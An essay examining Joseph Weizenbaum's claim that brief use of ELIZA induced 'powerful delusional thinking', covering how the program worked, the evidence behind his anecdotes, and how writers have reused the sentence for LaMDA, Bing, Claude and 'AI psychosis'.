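# Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that ELIZA induced "powerful delusional thinking"

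## ELIZA and the page on which the sentence appears

ELIZA was a computer program that held typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words back into questions. About ten years later, in the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum looked back on how people had reacted to ELIZA. "What I had not realized," he wrote on page 7, "is that extremely short exposures to a relatively simple computer program could induce powerful ..."

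This wording matches a screenshot of the page in Besse's forum post *YSK the ELIZA effect*. Berry (2023) quotes the same words in *The Limits of Computation*, with one change of tense, but dates them to 1967, nine years too early.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

Readers can easily check how simple the "relatively simple" program was, because Weizenbaum (1966) published its method in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. His stated aim was to dispel the program's magic. He wrote that observers who see the inner workings of such a program find a collection of procedures and think "I could have written that".

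A user sat at a typewriter connected to a shared computer, typed a remark and pressed the carriage return twice. The program scanned the remark from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. Keywords could carry a rank, and the program responded to the highest-ranking one it found. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. If "everybody" ranks higher, the reply can be "Who in particular are you thinking of", whereas a reply based on "I" would only restate the remark. Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind.

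Each keyword came with decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a remark into parts, and each decomposition rule came with reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply out of those parts. Weizenbaum's illustration was the remark "It seems that you hate me". He compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear and little English who catches only "you" and "me". The matching pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which a zero stands for any number of words:

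| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Words matched | It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program discards the first component, replaces the 3 with the third component, and types "What makes you think I hate you". It doesn't use the meaning of "hate", and would have handled "admire" or a nonsense word the same way.

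Two further devices made the replies look less mechanical. First, the program used the templates for each pattern in turn, so that similar remarks got different replies. In the sample conversation Weizenbaum printed, the patient types that the program is not very aggressive, and it replies "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". Two remarks later, "You are afraid of me" fits the same pattern and gets the next template, "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". Second, the program cut remarks short. After saying that the program was not very aggressive, the patient had added, following a "but", that it did not want her to notice this, and the program ignored that part. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), whose group found the original source code in the MIT archives in 2021, report that "but" worked as a delimiter, like a comma or a full stop. Once the program had a keyword,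 it deleted everything after the next delimiter. The reply therefore reads as if a therapist had chosen which half of the remark to take up.

The most impressive reply in the sample is the last one, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ...". The patient has just said that her father is afraid of everybody and, when asked what else comes to mind about him, has typed "Bullies", which matches no keyword. For such cases the script held stock replies that fit almost anything, such as "Please go on", but the program could also reuse earlier remarks, through a mechanism that Weizenbaum described in *ELIZA* under the label MEMORY. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a remark, the program made an extra copy, ran it through one of four special templates and put the result in a queue. Twelve remarks earlier the patient had typed "Well, my boyfriend made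 me come here." The program dropped "Well", changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and attached the rest to the fixed opening "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your". When "Bullies" left it without a keyword, it used this result, which was the oldest item in the queue.

The program had no record of what a boyfriend or a bully is, and it would have printed the same stored line if she had typed "Wallpaper". Yet a reader sees a therapist who has connected the boyfriend with bullying. The program was 411 lines long, according to *ELIZA*, an exhibition text by Berry, Ciston and colleagues.

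ELIZA and DOCTOR were separate, although later accounts often merge them. ELIZA was the program that applied the rules, and DOCTOR was one of its scripts, which were files of keywords and rules that anyone could replace. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* quotes Weizenbaum calling ELIZA the name of a family and DOCTOR one member of it. Berry and colleagues found that other scripts taught arithmetic or served psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital.

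Weizenbaum deliberately chose a therapist for the main example. DOCTOR followed the approach of the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the client does most of the talking. Weizenbaum valued this setting because the therapist can act as if he knows nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The program therefore needed no knowledge of boats, because the person at the typewriter supplied the purpose.

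### What Weizenbaum built it for

Accounts differ on why Weizenbaum built ELIZA. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he wanted to demonstrate technical capacity, and human reactions were not his aim. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that he built it as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and that DOCTOR was only the example he needed to show the platform working.

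Shrager has some good evidence. The 1966 paper's full title presents ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. An unpublished outline in the MIT archives, signed by Weizenbaum, opens with the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. In 1962, before he came to MIT, Weizenbaum published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a short article on a program for a board game. In it he proposed, with some sarcasm, that the success of a programmer in this field be measured as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

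Shrager offers this reading as a hypothesis, however, and it may make Weizenbaum's plan seem tidier than it was. Most of the 1966 paper deals with text manipulation, and by Shrager's own account Weizenbaum never ran the experiments that the platform was supposedly for. Still, the Smithsonian version is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion, which sketches those experiments. Subjects would believe that a person at another typewriter was writing the replies. The experimenter could then gradually make the program worse and see when subjects stopped believing this. Or the experimenter could tell subjects from the start that they were dealing with a machine, and find out what they came to believe about it.

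In the same passage he reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. The report is thin evidence because he did not give the number of subjects, what they had been told beforehand, or how long they had typed. But it shows that by 1966 he knew the program could mislead people about what was answering them.

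Weizenbaum also gave a fairly calm explanation. People in any conversation make generous assumptions about their partner and will reinterpret an odd reply to keep those assumptions, but not "against all odds", he wrote. When the excuses pile up and contradict one another, the image may crumble, and the speaker concludes that the partner was not so clever after all. In 1966, then, he described an illusion that ordinary evidence could break, and he used the language of delusion only later, in the book.

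### The three reactions

The book's introduction lists three reactions to ELIZA that surprised Weizenbaum. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, summarizes them as therapists proposing automated therapy, people wanting to converse with the program in private, and a belief that it had solved natural language understanding.

The first came from psychiatry, where *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed that computers conduct treatment. A passage reprinted by EMHIC Global describes such a system handling "several hundred patients an hour", with the human therapist still helping to design and operate it. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, had collaborated with Weizenbaum for a time, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, which also describes fierce arguments over whether a machine should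 act as a therapist even where the alternative was no help at all. The proposal appeared in February 1966, one month after the ELIZA paper, so it probably grew out of the same circle of research and owed little to the published article.

The sentence about "powerful delusional thinking" belongs to Weizenbaum's discussion of the second reaction, which concerned the people at the typewriter. He wrote on page 6 that he was startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people who conversed with DOCTOR became emotionally involved, and by how "unequivocally" they treated the computer as human. Berry quotes this passage. Weizenbaum's examples include his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed. At the top of page 7 he concluded that people were talking to the computer "as if it were a person" whom one could usefully address in intimate terms.

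In the text in Besse's screenshot, Weizenbaum then qualifies this by acknowledging two things he already knew. He knew that people form emotional bonds with machines of all kinds, and he names musical instruments, motorcycles and cars. He also knew from long experience that many programmers have strong emotional ties to their computers, often after only short exposures. He then turns to what he "had not realized".

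The order of the passage narrows what surprised Weizenbaum. He already knew that people become attached to machines, and that attachment can form quickly. He presents three things as new: the exposures were *extremely* short, the people were "quite normal" and not programmers, and the result deserved to be called delusional thinking, not merely an emotional tie. In an essay published the year before the book, Weizenbaum (1975) had traced the programmers' condition to a sense of omnipotence, writing that no emperor ever had such absolute authority over obedient actors. That explanation could not cover DOCTOR's users, who commanded nothing and mostly answered questions.

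Weizenbaum is also writing in retrospect, since "had not realized" refers to a discovery he made in the 1960s and wrote up in the 1970s. In the next line, he says the insight led him to attach new importance to the relationship between the individual and the computer, and to resolve to think about it. He gives no count of users and makes no predictions about later machines.

The third reaction Weizenbaum describes is that of readers rather than users. Many people concluded that ELIZA had shown a general solution to the problem of computer understanding of language. He had tried to say in his paper that no such solution was possible, since people understand language only within contexts that they partly share, and he complains that readers often ignored this. They were now misreading Terry Winograd's more advanced language program in the same way. He was struck by the "enormously exaggerated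 attributions" that even a well-educated audience would make to a technology it did not understand. It is curious that the word "delusional" appears under the second reaction and not this one, where he explicitly describes a false belief about what the program could do.

Writers now usually call both reactions the "ELIZA effect". The standard definition comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together. His example was someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful because its screen displays "THANK YOU". Gruber (2026) quotes both this definition and that of the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who describes a general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Neither definition requires a delusion in any medical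 sense, or even an emotional bond.

It is unclear who coined the term *ELIZA effect*. Boing Boing's *Eliza* (2011) credits Turkle, as many accounts do. Hofstadter did not claim to have coined it. In the extracts that Harkness (2017) collected in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, he writes that the illusion is "generally known as" the Eliza effect, which implies that the name was already common. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, attributes the term to the AI community and defines it more broadly as the way people attach associations from past experience to a symbol, as when a plus sign suggests addition. The term most likely arose in conversation among researchers, with no single author.

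Weizenbaum drew a political conclusion from the third reaction. He reasoned on page 7 that public decisions about a new technology depend more on what the public attributes to it than on what it can do, so wild misconceptions will produce misguided decisions. The rest of the book also argues that some tasks should stay with people even if computers could perform them. RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, describes the book's purpose as showing that there are activities computers ought not to engage in and research that ought not to be done. Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might reach "correct" decisions in court or in psychiatry, but he objected, in a passage from page 227 that Berry quotes, that it would reach them on bases "no human being should be willing to accept".

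The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* identifies the book's central question as whether human thought is entirely computable. Weizenbaum's answer was no. He thought that computers had strengthened an older habit of seeing society as a matter of calculation and people as mechanisms, and that they had helped preserve institutions that might otherwise have had to change. The reaction to ELIZA moved him to write the book, according to ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), but Shrager observes that the book mentions the program very little. The case against handing judgment to machines does not depend on whether DOCTOR's users were deluded.

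## What the sentence claims and what Weizenbaum had seen

Even if the book's argument doesn't need deluded users, the sentence on page 7 is a factual claim about people typing to ELIZA. Weizenbaum wrote only that short exposures "could induce" delusional thinking, so a handful of real cases would make the claim true, but it is hard to decide what would count as a case.

"Extremely short" fits the one session Weizenbaum describes in any detail, in which his secretary typed "only a few interchanges". But she had already watched him work on the program for months, so her exposure was short only if we exclude that time. Weizenbaum doesn't say how long other people's sessions lasted, but some sat at the terminal for hours, according to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*.

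Weizenbaum seems to use "quite normal people" in the everyday sense, to mean people with no known mental illness. DOCTOR was a popular demonstration at MIT because visitors needed no specialist knowledge to take part, and copies soon spread to other institutions. He reports no assessment of anyone's mental health before or after a session.

"Induce" is the hardest word to support, because it means that the program caused the delusional thinking. To show that, Weizenbaum would have needed a comparison, for instance with people who typed to a human or to a duller script, and he made none. He explained in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that first-time users of DOCTOR were told to adopt "a role-playing frame of mind". They were to imagine a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist, and under no circumstances leave the role. When users did leave it, the replies got worse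 very quickly. So someone who addressed the computer as a therapist was at least partly following instructions.

### Four things that "delusional" could mean

Weizenbaum doesn't define "delusional thinking", and the phrase could cover four quite different states.

| Possible meaning | Does it need a false belief? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the program is human | Yes, about who or what is answering | The user is surprised, or refuses to accept it, on hearing that a computer wrote the replies |
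| Believing that the program understands | Yes, about what the program can do | The user expects it to know things or draw conclusions that are beyond it |
| As-if behaviour: treating the program as a person while knowing that it is a program | No | The user confides in it or takes offence, yet says when asked that it is a machine |
| Clinical delusion | Yes, and one that withstands clear evidence | The user keeps the belief after seeing how the program works |

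The evidence for the first meaning is the 1966 paper's remark that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Oddly, the passage in the book does not mention those subjects. Weizenbaum writes that people talked to the computer "as if" it were a person, wording that fits the third meaning, yet three sentences later he calls the result delusional.

The second meaning is hard to pin down because Weizenbaum's view of machine understanding was generous in the 1960s. In his 1967 paper, he argued that no one ever understands another person completely. People understand one another "within acceptable tolerances", and what is acceptable depends on the purpose of the conversation, so he thought a machine's understanding should also be judged against a purpose. He wrote that we feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and finally answers ours, and by such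 criteria he was willing to say that the programs in his paper "understood what they were being told". He was more critical of DOCTOR, which he thought kept up an illusion by hiding its misunderstandings. Still, a user in 1967 who credited ELIZA with some understanding held a view close to the one Weizenbaum had published.

By 1976 Weizenbaum regarded such attributions as wildly exaggerated, but his explanation makes them look like reasonable mistakes. Most people, he argued, have no idea how a computer works. Unless they are as skeptical of it as they would be of a stage magician, they can explain its performance only by analogy with their own thinking. Nobody can imagine a person who could produce ELIZA's half of a conversation but do nothing else with language, so people overestimate the program. Since this error comes from missing information, one would expect an explanation to correct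 it.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. Nothing that Weizenbaum published about ELIZA's users describes a clinical delusion in this sense. The closest case comes from a later retelling, IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, which reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum had explained that the machine understood nothing. But a sense of intimacy is a feeling, and people can keep it while accepting the explanation, just as many readers cry over a novel on the second reading.

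### The secretary and the stored conversations

Weizenbaum supports the sentence with two incidents in the book. The better known one was already in the 1967 paper, and the two accounts hardly differ in their facts. In the 1967 version, the secretary has watched him work for a long time and asks to try the system. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he writes. She types a few sentences, turns to him and says, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In the 1976 version, she has watched him for many months and "therefore surely knew" that it was merely a program, and she makes the same request after a few interchanges.

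Weizenbaum later changed how he used the story. In 1967 he offered it as evidence of how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding", then discussed technical shortcomings. He wrote that DOCTOR was "certainly fun", but that a better program would reveal the misunderstandings that DOCTOR hid. Nine years later he used the same request to introduce one of the shocks that moved him to write a book. He reports no new observation of her in between. The word "delusional" therefore reflects a change in his judgment of the episode, and probably of his whole field, more than anything further he had learned about her.

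In a third account, a recording broadcast by the radio programme and podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he asked the secretary to his office, "sat her down at the keyboard" and looked over her shoulder to check that everything was working. In his 1967 account, the session was her idea. If the recorded version is right, she was an employee whose boss had told her to type about a personal problem while he read each line, and her request needs little explanation.

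In either version she knew that she was using a program, so the story counts against the first meaning of "delusional". It fits the second, since she may have felt that the program understood her, and it also fits as-if behaviour. But it would fit equally well if she knew exactly what ELIZA was and wanted to type something she would rather her employer didn't see. People want privacy for their diaries too, without believing that the paper understands them. No version reports what she typed or what she said about it afterwards. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick writes that she "knew perfectly well how ELIZA worked", but Weizenbaum said only that she knew it was a program.

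The second incident involved more people but gets less attention. Weizenbaum suggested that he might rig the system so he could examine every conversation people had held with it, for example overnight. Users promptly accused him of proposing to spy on "people's most intimate thoughts". He calls this "clear evidence" that they were confiding in the computer as if it were a person.

The complaints are good evidence that people had typed intimate things, or at least things they wanted to keep to themselves. They are stronger evidence of this than the secretary's request. But they are evidence against delusion, because the users objected to a human reader. If the users had thought a person was writing the replies, they would have assumed somebody had already read their secrets, and one more reader would have mattered less. Their anger makes most sense if they firmly distinguished the computer,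 which they felt they could tell anything, from Weizenbaum. He doesn't say how many people complained.

### The "young lady" of the published dialogue

Berry and Ciston (2024) point out that later writers often merge two figures whom Weizenbaum kept apart. The secretary appears on page 6 of his book, while the famous conversation that begins "Men are all alike" is on pages 3 and 4, where he attributes it to "a young lady". Many readers therefore picture the secretary typing that conversation, which gives her depression, a boyfriend and a frightened father that no account of her mentions. These details make her request for privacy look like the act of a troubled woman who has found a confidant.

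The dialogue is not a plain transcript either. Berry and Ciston compared its versions and found hand-edited records in the MIT archives. In a printout dated 22 March 1965, the program says it is sorry to hear the patient is depressed. She replies "He's right. I am unhappy", and soon afterwards hopes to get along better with her father. Her mother doesn't appear. Another early version adds the line "i need some help, that much is clear". In the 1966 paper, "He's right" has become "It's true", the help line ends "that much seems certain", and the patient talks of perhaps learning to get along with her mother instead. The text then stays much the same through 1976. Berry and Ciston think it likely that Weizenbaum assembled it from several conversations, and they have discussed whether the women might be composites or a running joke at MIT. The dialogue therefore can't serve as a record of how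 one person reacted, though it can illustrate how the program worked.

Berry and Ciston have little doubt that the secretary existed. One informant, who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s, even claims that she was the original young lady after all. On 1 August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her, but they did not publish the name there. Their group's book, *Inventing ELIZA*, came out in 2026, and Gleick, who retells the story in a review of it, still calls her only "Weizenbaum's secretary". Tom Holloway's play *Eliza* has a character called "Becky", but the play is a thriller "inspired by true events" and is not evidence of the secretary's name.

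### Other explanations of the same behaviour

Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam always heard the secretary story as "soaked in arrogance". On 99% Invisible she says that her father took the secretary's request as a sign of stupidity and missed the human need behind it, a need for somewhere to put her feelings so strong that she would accept even a computer program. Her criticism of his tone seems fair, though in the book's introduction he does go on to ask why people so readily invest their "most private feelings" in a computer. But her account of the secretary has the same weakness as his, because she infers a need from the same single sentence that he took as evidence of delusion.

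The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who taught at MIT alongside Weizenbaum in the 1970s, puts more weight on how users helped sustain the illusion. In *Alone Together* (2011) she recalls students who knew that ELIZA did not know or understand anything but still wanted to be alone with it and tell it their secrets. She calls this complicity, since people filled in the gaps and steered toward remarks that the program could handle. Weizenbaum might have answered that someone who avoids every question that could expose an illusion behaves much like someone with a fixed belief. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, so one has to ask users what they think, and by Turkle's account these students did not believe that ELIZA understood them.

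A related view is that people were playing. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of digital media, argues in *Expressive Processing* (2009) that ELIZA's illusion tends to collapse once people play with it freely, and that the way it collapses exposes the simple process underneath. Weizenbaum's daughters seem to have played with it this way. One of them, Sharon, told The Attic that they would try to trip ELIZA up and make it talk like a television robot, according to Invention & Technology. Weizenbaum himself writes of DOCTOR being "played" and calls it "a national plaything". The best objection to this reading is the protest over the stored conversations, because people rarely accuse anyone of spying on a game. But people can play and confess at the same time, as when someone tells the truth while joking.

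Shrager's account of ELIZA as a platform for studying interpretation suggests a still less dramatic explanation. Users assumed that a reply made sense and then found the sense, as everyone does in conversation. Weizenbaum demonstrated this on his own readers in 1967. After printing the dialogue, he told them that any continuity they had noticed in it, apart from the last reply, was an illusion, since each response depended only on the remark just before it. Those readers had no emotional stake and knew they were looking at a computer's output. This explanation covers how the replies acquired meaning, but not why people confided. Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, describes the difference between talking to ELIZA and talking to a person as the capacity to build mutual intelligibility. A human partner notices a misunderstanding and helps to repair it. With DOCTOR, the user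 did all the repairs, so a wrong impression could last longer than it would between two people.

A false belief about a computer could also end abruptly. One of Weizenbaum's daughters recalls on 99% Invisible that at about ten she asked to be left alone with her father's computer, convinced that it had powerful insights into people. She typed a question about what her sister Miriam was doing, and then one about what Miriam was wearing. Weizenbaum had set the machine to work as a plain typewriter, so it didn't reply. After waiting a long time for an answer, she left in disgust at how little it knew.

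The literary scholar Sarah Dillon raises a different problem in *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* (2020). She argues that explaining how the program works isn't enough, and that the gendering of the story needs criticism too. The program has a woman's name, taken from a character whom a man teaches to speak. The person fooled by it is an unnamed secretary, and the man who sees through it tells the story. Berry and Ciston make a similar complaint about the records, in which the men of the project have names and photographs. These criticisms give strong reason to distrust the anecdote's portrayal of the secretary. They give less reason to doubt Weizenbaum's general claim, since the users who protested were simply "people", and he was at least as scornful of the psychiatrists who wanted to automate therapy.

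### Measurements of brief exposure

Researchers have since measured two of the four meanings under controlled conditions. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, included a version of ELIZA in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. The interrogators were students at the university and paid participants recruited online. They chose ELIZA over the person in 23% of its tests, and they chose GPT-4.5, when it was instructed to adopt a particular human persona, in 73%.

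The share of interrogators who believed ELIZA was human after five minutes may be much lower than its 23% win rate suggests, because they had to choose an answer even if they had no idea. If 46% had guessed at random and everyone else had answered correctly, ELIZA would also have won 23% of the time. Interrogators' expectations of AI can also affect the result. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, some took ELIZA for an uncooperative human because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI system. People could hardly have made that mistake in 1966. The result does show that short exposure can leave ordinary people wrong about what is answering them, but these people were guessing in a game and had no reason to hold on to their guess afterwards.

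As-if behaviour has a longer experimental history. From the early 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether findings about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In the politeness experiments, which Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in 1999, participants worked with a computer and then evaluated its performance. Some answered the questions on the same machine, others on an identical machine or on paper. People usually soften their judgment of someone when that person asks for it, and the participants did the same for the computer. Those who answered on the machine they were rating gave it higher marks. The first experiment used text and had 30 participants. A second, also with 30 participants, found the same with recorded voices.

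The participants were experienced computer users, and people in this line of research consistently denied that they would treat a computer socially or that doing so would make sense. Nass and Moon concluded in 2000 that these social responses are "mindless", meaning that a few social cues trigger a habit without any belief that the machine has feelings. This is close to what Weizenbaum saw in his secretary, and people can respond this way without being deluded.

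However, the finding has not held up well for ordinary computers. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were not polite to small handheld machines. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study in 2023 and found that participants no longer gave a desktop computer the softer rating. The original study had about ten people in each group, so its results may have been partly due to chance. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. If so, Weizenbaum saw the response when it would have been strongest, because hardly anyone who used ELIZA had ever had a computer answer them in English.

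## How the sentence has been reused since 2022

Writers today mostly quote the sentence to explain how people react to much newer programs. Before 2022, it had already appeared outside the book, in Wikipedia's coverage of ELIZA and in some journalism. In December 2019, 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, an article published with the podcast episode, quoted it in full alongside Weizenbaum's worry that chatbots would one day regularly pass for human. IEEE Spectrum used only the words "delusional thinking" the same year.

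Nobody seems to have counted how often people quote the sentence. In a 2023 Guardian essay, Ben Tarnoff observed that ELIZA had come up within a year in that newspaper, the New York Times, the Atlantic and elsewhere. But he was talking about the program, and his own essay discusses it at length without quoting the sentence. Individual quotations can show what people wanted the sentence to prove, but not how common each use is or whether people now quote it more often.

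### Machine sentience

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer on Google's Responsible AI team, said publicly that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told The Washington Post. Google put him on leave and announced in July that it was firing him. By then, according to *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Problem with Sentience* (Silk, 2022), he had found a lawyer to act for the program. AI researchers were mostly scornful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "Nonsense on Stilts" in a post that Fortune (2022) reproduced.

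At least two writers used the sentence against Lemoine that month. In the Atlantic article *Google’s ‘Sentient’ Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future*, Bogost (2022) quoted it in full and named the book. He took it for granted that LaMDA was not sentient, and asked why an engineer who understood such systems had concluded otherwise. Part of his answer was that Lemoine asked leading questions. Early in the published conversations, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Bogost also argued that technical knowledge gives little protection. Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining a program would break its spell, but today even the people who build these systems can't always explain their output.

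Bogost then moved away from the word "delusional". He wrote that he "wouldn't call it an error, even" to respond emotionally to a program, since people also love places, foods and works of art. He thought Lemoine's mistake was to treat his feelings as evidence that LaMDA was alive. This position is clearer than Weizenbaum's because it separates attachment, which requires no false belief, from a conclusion that someone may draw from it.

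An article on the website Junkee, *No, Google's Chatbot Isn't Sentient, We're Just Idiots*, offered the sentence as proof of what Marcus calls the "gullibility gap", a tendency to see minds in machines much as people see Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun.

Most of the sentence fits Lemoine badly. He worked on AI professionally, he reached his view over a series of conversations, and LaMDA was a large neural network. "Delusional" fits him better than it fit Weizenbaum's secretary, though, because he stated a belief about the machine and kept it after his employer had investigated and rejected it. He said that the belief rested on his religion and that no scientific framework existed for deciding the question, which made it hard for anyone to change his mind with evidence.

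Writers quoted the sentence again in February 2023, when journalists were trying out the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Vincent (2023), in *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*, published in The Verge, printed it twice, once in the text and once as a pull quote. He criticized Kevin Roose of the New York Times and the newsletter writer Ben Thompson, among others. Both had written that they did not think the chatbot was sentient, but Vincent argued that their longer accounts showed they "want to believe". He therefore applied the sentence to people who explicitly denied the false belief, much as Weizenbaum had applied it to a secretary who knew she was using a program.

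Vincent also argued that ELIZA was "relatively simple" but today's programs are not, and that the design of today's programs encourages such delusions. Other writers often leave this step to the reader. It implies that the effect must now be stronger, which is plausible but doesn't follow from Weizenbaum's sentence. A more capable program can keep up an illusion for longer, but someone who thinks that an LLM chatbot has understood a question may also be much less mistaken than someone who thought so of ELIZA. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, told Smithsonian Magazine that comparing the two is like comparing a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane.

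The most prominent recent target is the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. In two essays in May 2026, he described hours of "intensive conversation" with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He gave it the text of a novel he was writing and found its response so sensitive that he replied, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He renamed it Claudia and wrote that he treated it exactly as he would a very intelligent friend. Gleick opens his review with this story and says that Dawkins "appears to have gone a bit mad". He then introduces the ELIZA effect as computer scientists' name for "this delusion", and quotes Weizenbaum's sentence a few paragraphs later.

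Dawkins did at least assert what Gleick considers false, which few of ELIZA's users are known to have done. But he did so after hours of conversation, and he was less certain than the exclamation suggests. He wrote that when he suspects Claudia is not conscious, he doesn't tell her, for fear of hurting her feelings. He may have been joking, but someone who admits to such suspicions does not hold a fixed belief.

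To call Dawkins deluded is also to assume that the question of Claude's consciousness has an answer and that he got it wrong. Weizenbaum could show readers ELIZA's rules, but printing Claude's code would not yet settle whether it is conscious. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, Claude replied that it did not know with any certainty whether it had an inner life. Gleick may well be right that it has none, but a remark about ELIZA can't establish that.

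### Confiding and attachment

Other writers set sentience aside and apply Weizenbaum's remark to people who confide in chatbots or grow fond of them. An early example was *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, a February 2023 essay in the newsletter The Convivial Society. It discussed both Bing and Replika, a companion app whose users were distressed after the company shut off erotic conversations. One user compared the change to losing a best friend.

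The essay quotes the sentence in full and then disputes it. It accepts "delusional" as one way of putting it, but suggests that lonely people may simply have found it hard to resist "the illusion that they were being heard". This changes Weizenbaum's "quite normal" people to lonely ones and their delusion to an illusion. Nothing on record shows that ELIZA's users were lonely, so the revision has no more historical support than the original. It fits Replika's users better, because they had lost conversations they valued and could grieve for them while knowing exactly what the app was.

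Tarnoff's essay appeared in The Guardian in July 2023. As evidence of how people reacted to ELIZA, he cites the 1966 remark about subjects who were hard to convince and the 1967 version of the secretary story. He explains these reactions through transference, Sigmund Freud's term for the way people direct feelings about someone in their past at someone in their present. He comes closest to the sentence when he attributes to Weizenbaum the question of why people had reacted "so delusionally", especially experts who should have known better. His examples are the psychiatrists who hailed automated therapy and the computer scientists who thought ELIZA had solved language understanding. Tarnoff thus attributes delusion mainly to professionals who overrated the program, which is arguably a better use of the word than Weizenbaum's.

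*This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI* (Korducki, 2025), published by History.com, quotes the sentence in full to show how deeply users' intimate disclosures disturbed Weizenbaum. The writer Brian Merchant tells Korducki that Weizenbaum also recognized that whoever owned the computers could exploit people's desire for relationships for profit. The sentence doesn't mention owners, so his claim needs other evidence. Korducki also writes that Weizenbaum regretted ELIZA "almost immediately", which is hard to reconcile with his comment in 1967 that DOCTOR was "certainly fun".

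In January 2026, Smithsonian Magazine joined two remarks that Weizenbaum made ten years apart. It quotes his 1966 report that some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, says that "this realization" alarmed him, and then quotes the 1976 sentence. In the 1976 book, Weizenbaum was discussing people who confided in what they knew to be a computer, but a reader of the article will naturally conclude that "delusional thinking" meant mistaking ELIZA for a person. The article later moves from headlines about delusional thinking to users who fall in love with AI companions, and Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam says her father would have seen the tragedy of people "literally attaching to code".

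She may be right about her father, but this sentence is a poor one to quote about attachment, because just before it Weizenbaum wrote that he already knew people formed emotional bonds with machines. His remark on page 6 about how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved fits these writers' point better. The Convivial Society quotes both remarks.

### AI psychosis

The sentence's vocabulary seems to suit AI psychosis closely, since it includes a cause, a delusion and victims who were previously well. AI psychosis is a press label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Besse posted the sentence on a forum in about October 2025, under the heading of the ELIZA effect. The post did not mention psychosis, but the replies soon did. One commenter reasoned that if such a basic program could make people "go a little insane", today's AI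 must be doing far worse. Another answered that there was no need to imagine it, and linked to an article on AI psychosis.

Willison (2026), a software developer with a popular blog, posted the sentence on 8 March 2026 with its author and year but no comment. Many readers probably thought of AI psychosis, which was in the news, but the post doesn't mention it, so it is weak evidence of what Willison meant. Nazzal's newsletter *Her Name Was ELIZA* is more direct. It opens with the quotation under the subtitle "Machine induced delusional thinking is not new".

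Jonathan Jarry, a science communicator at McGill University, makes the fullest argument of this kind. In his April 2026 article for McGill, *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”*, he calls the sentence "a warning" and writes that if we had only listened to Weizenbaum, "we wouldn't be where we are today". Jarry defines psychosis as a loss of contact with reality, so his readers will take "delusional" in its clinical sense. The evidence about ELIZA's users doesn't support that reading. Jarry is also more careful about causes than Weizenbaum, who used the verb "induce", and notes that nobody has proved that talking to a chatbot causes a break from reality.

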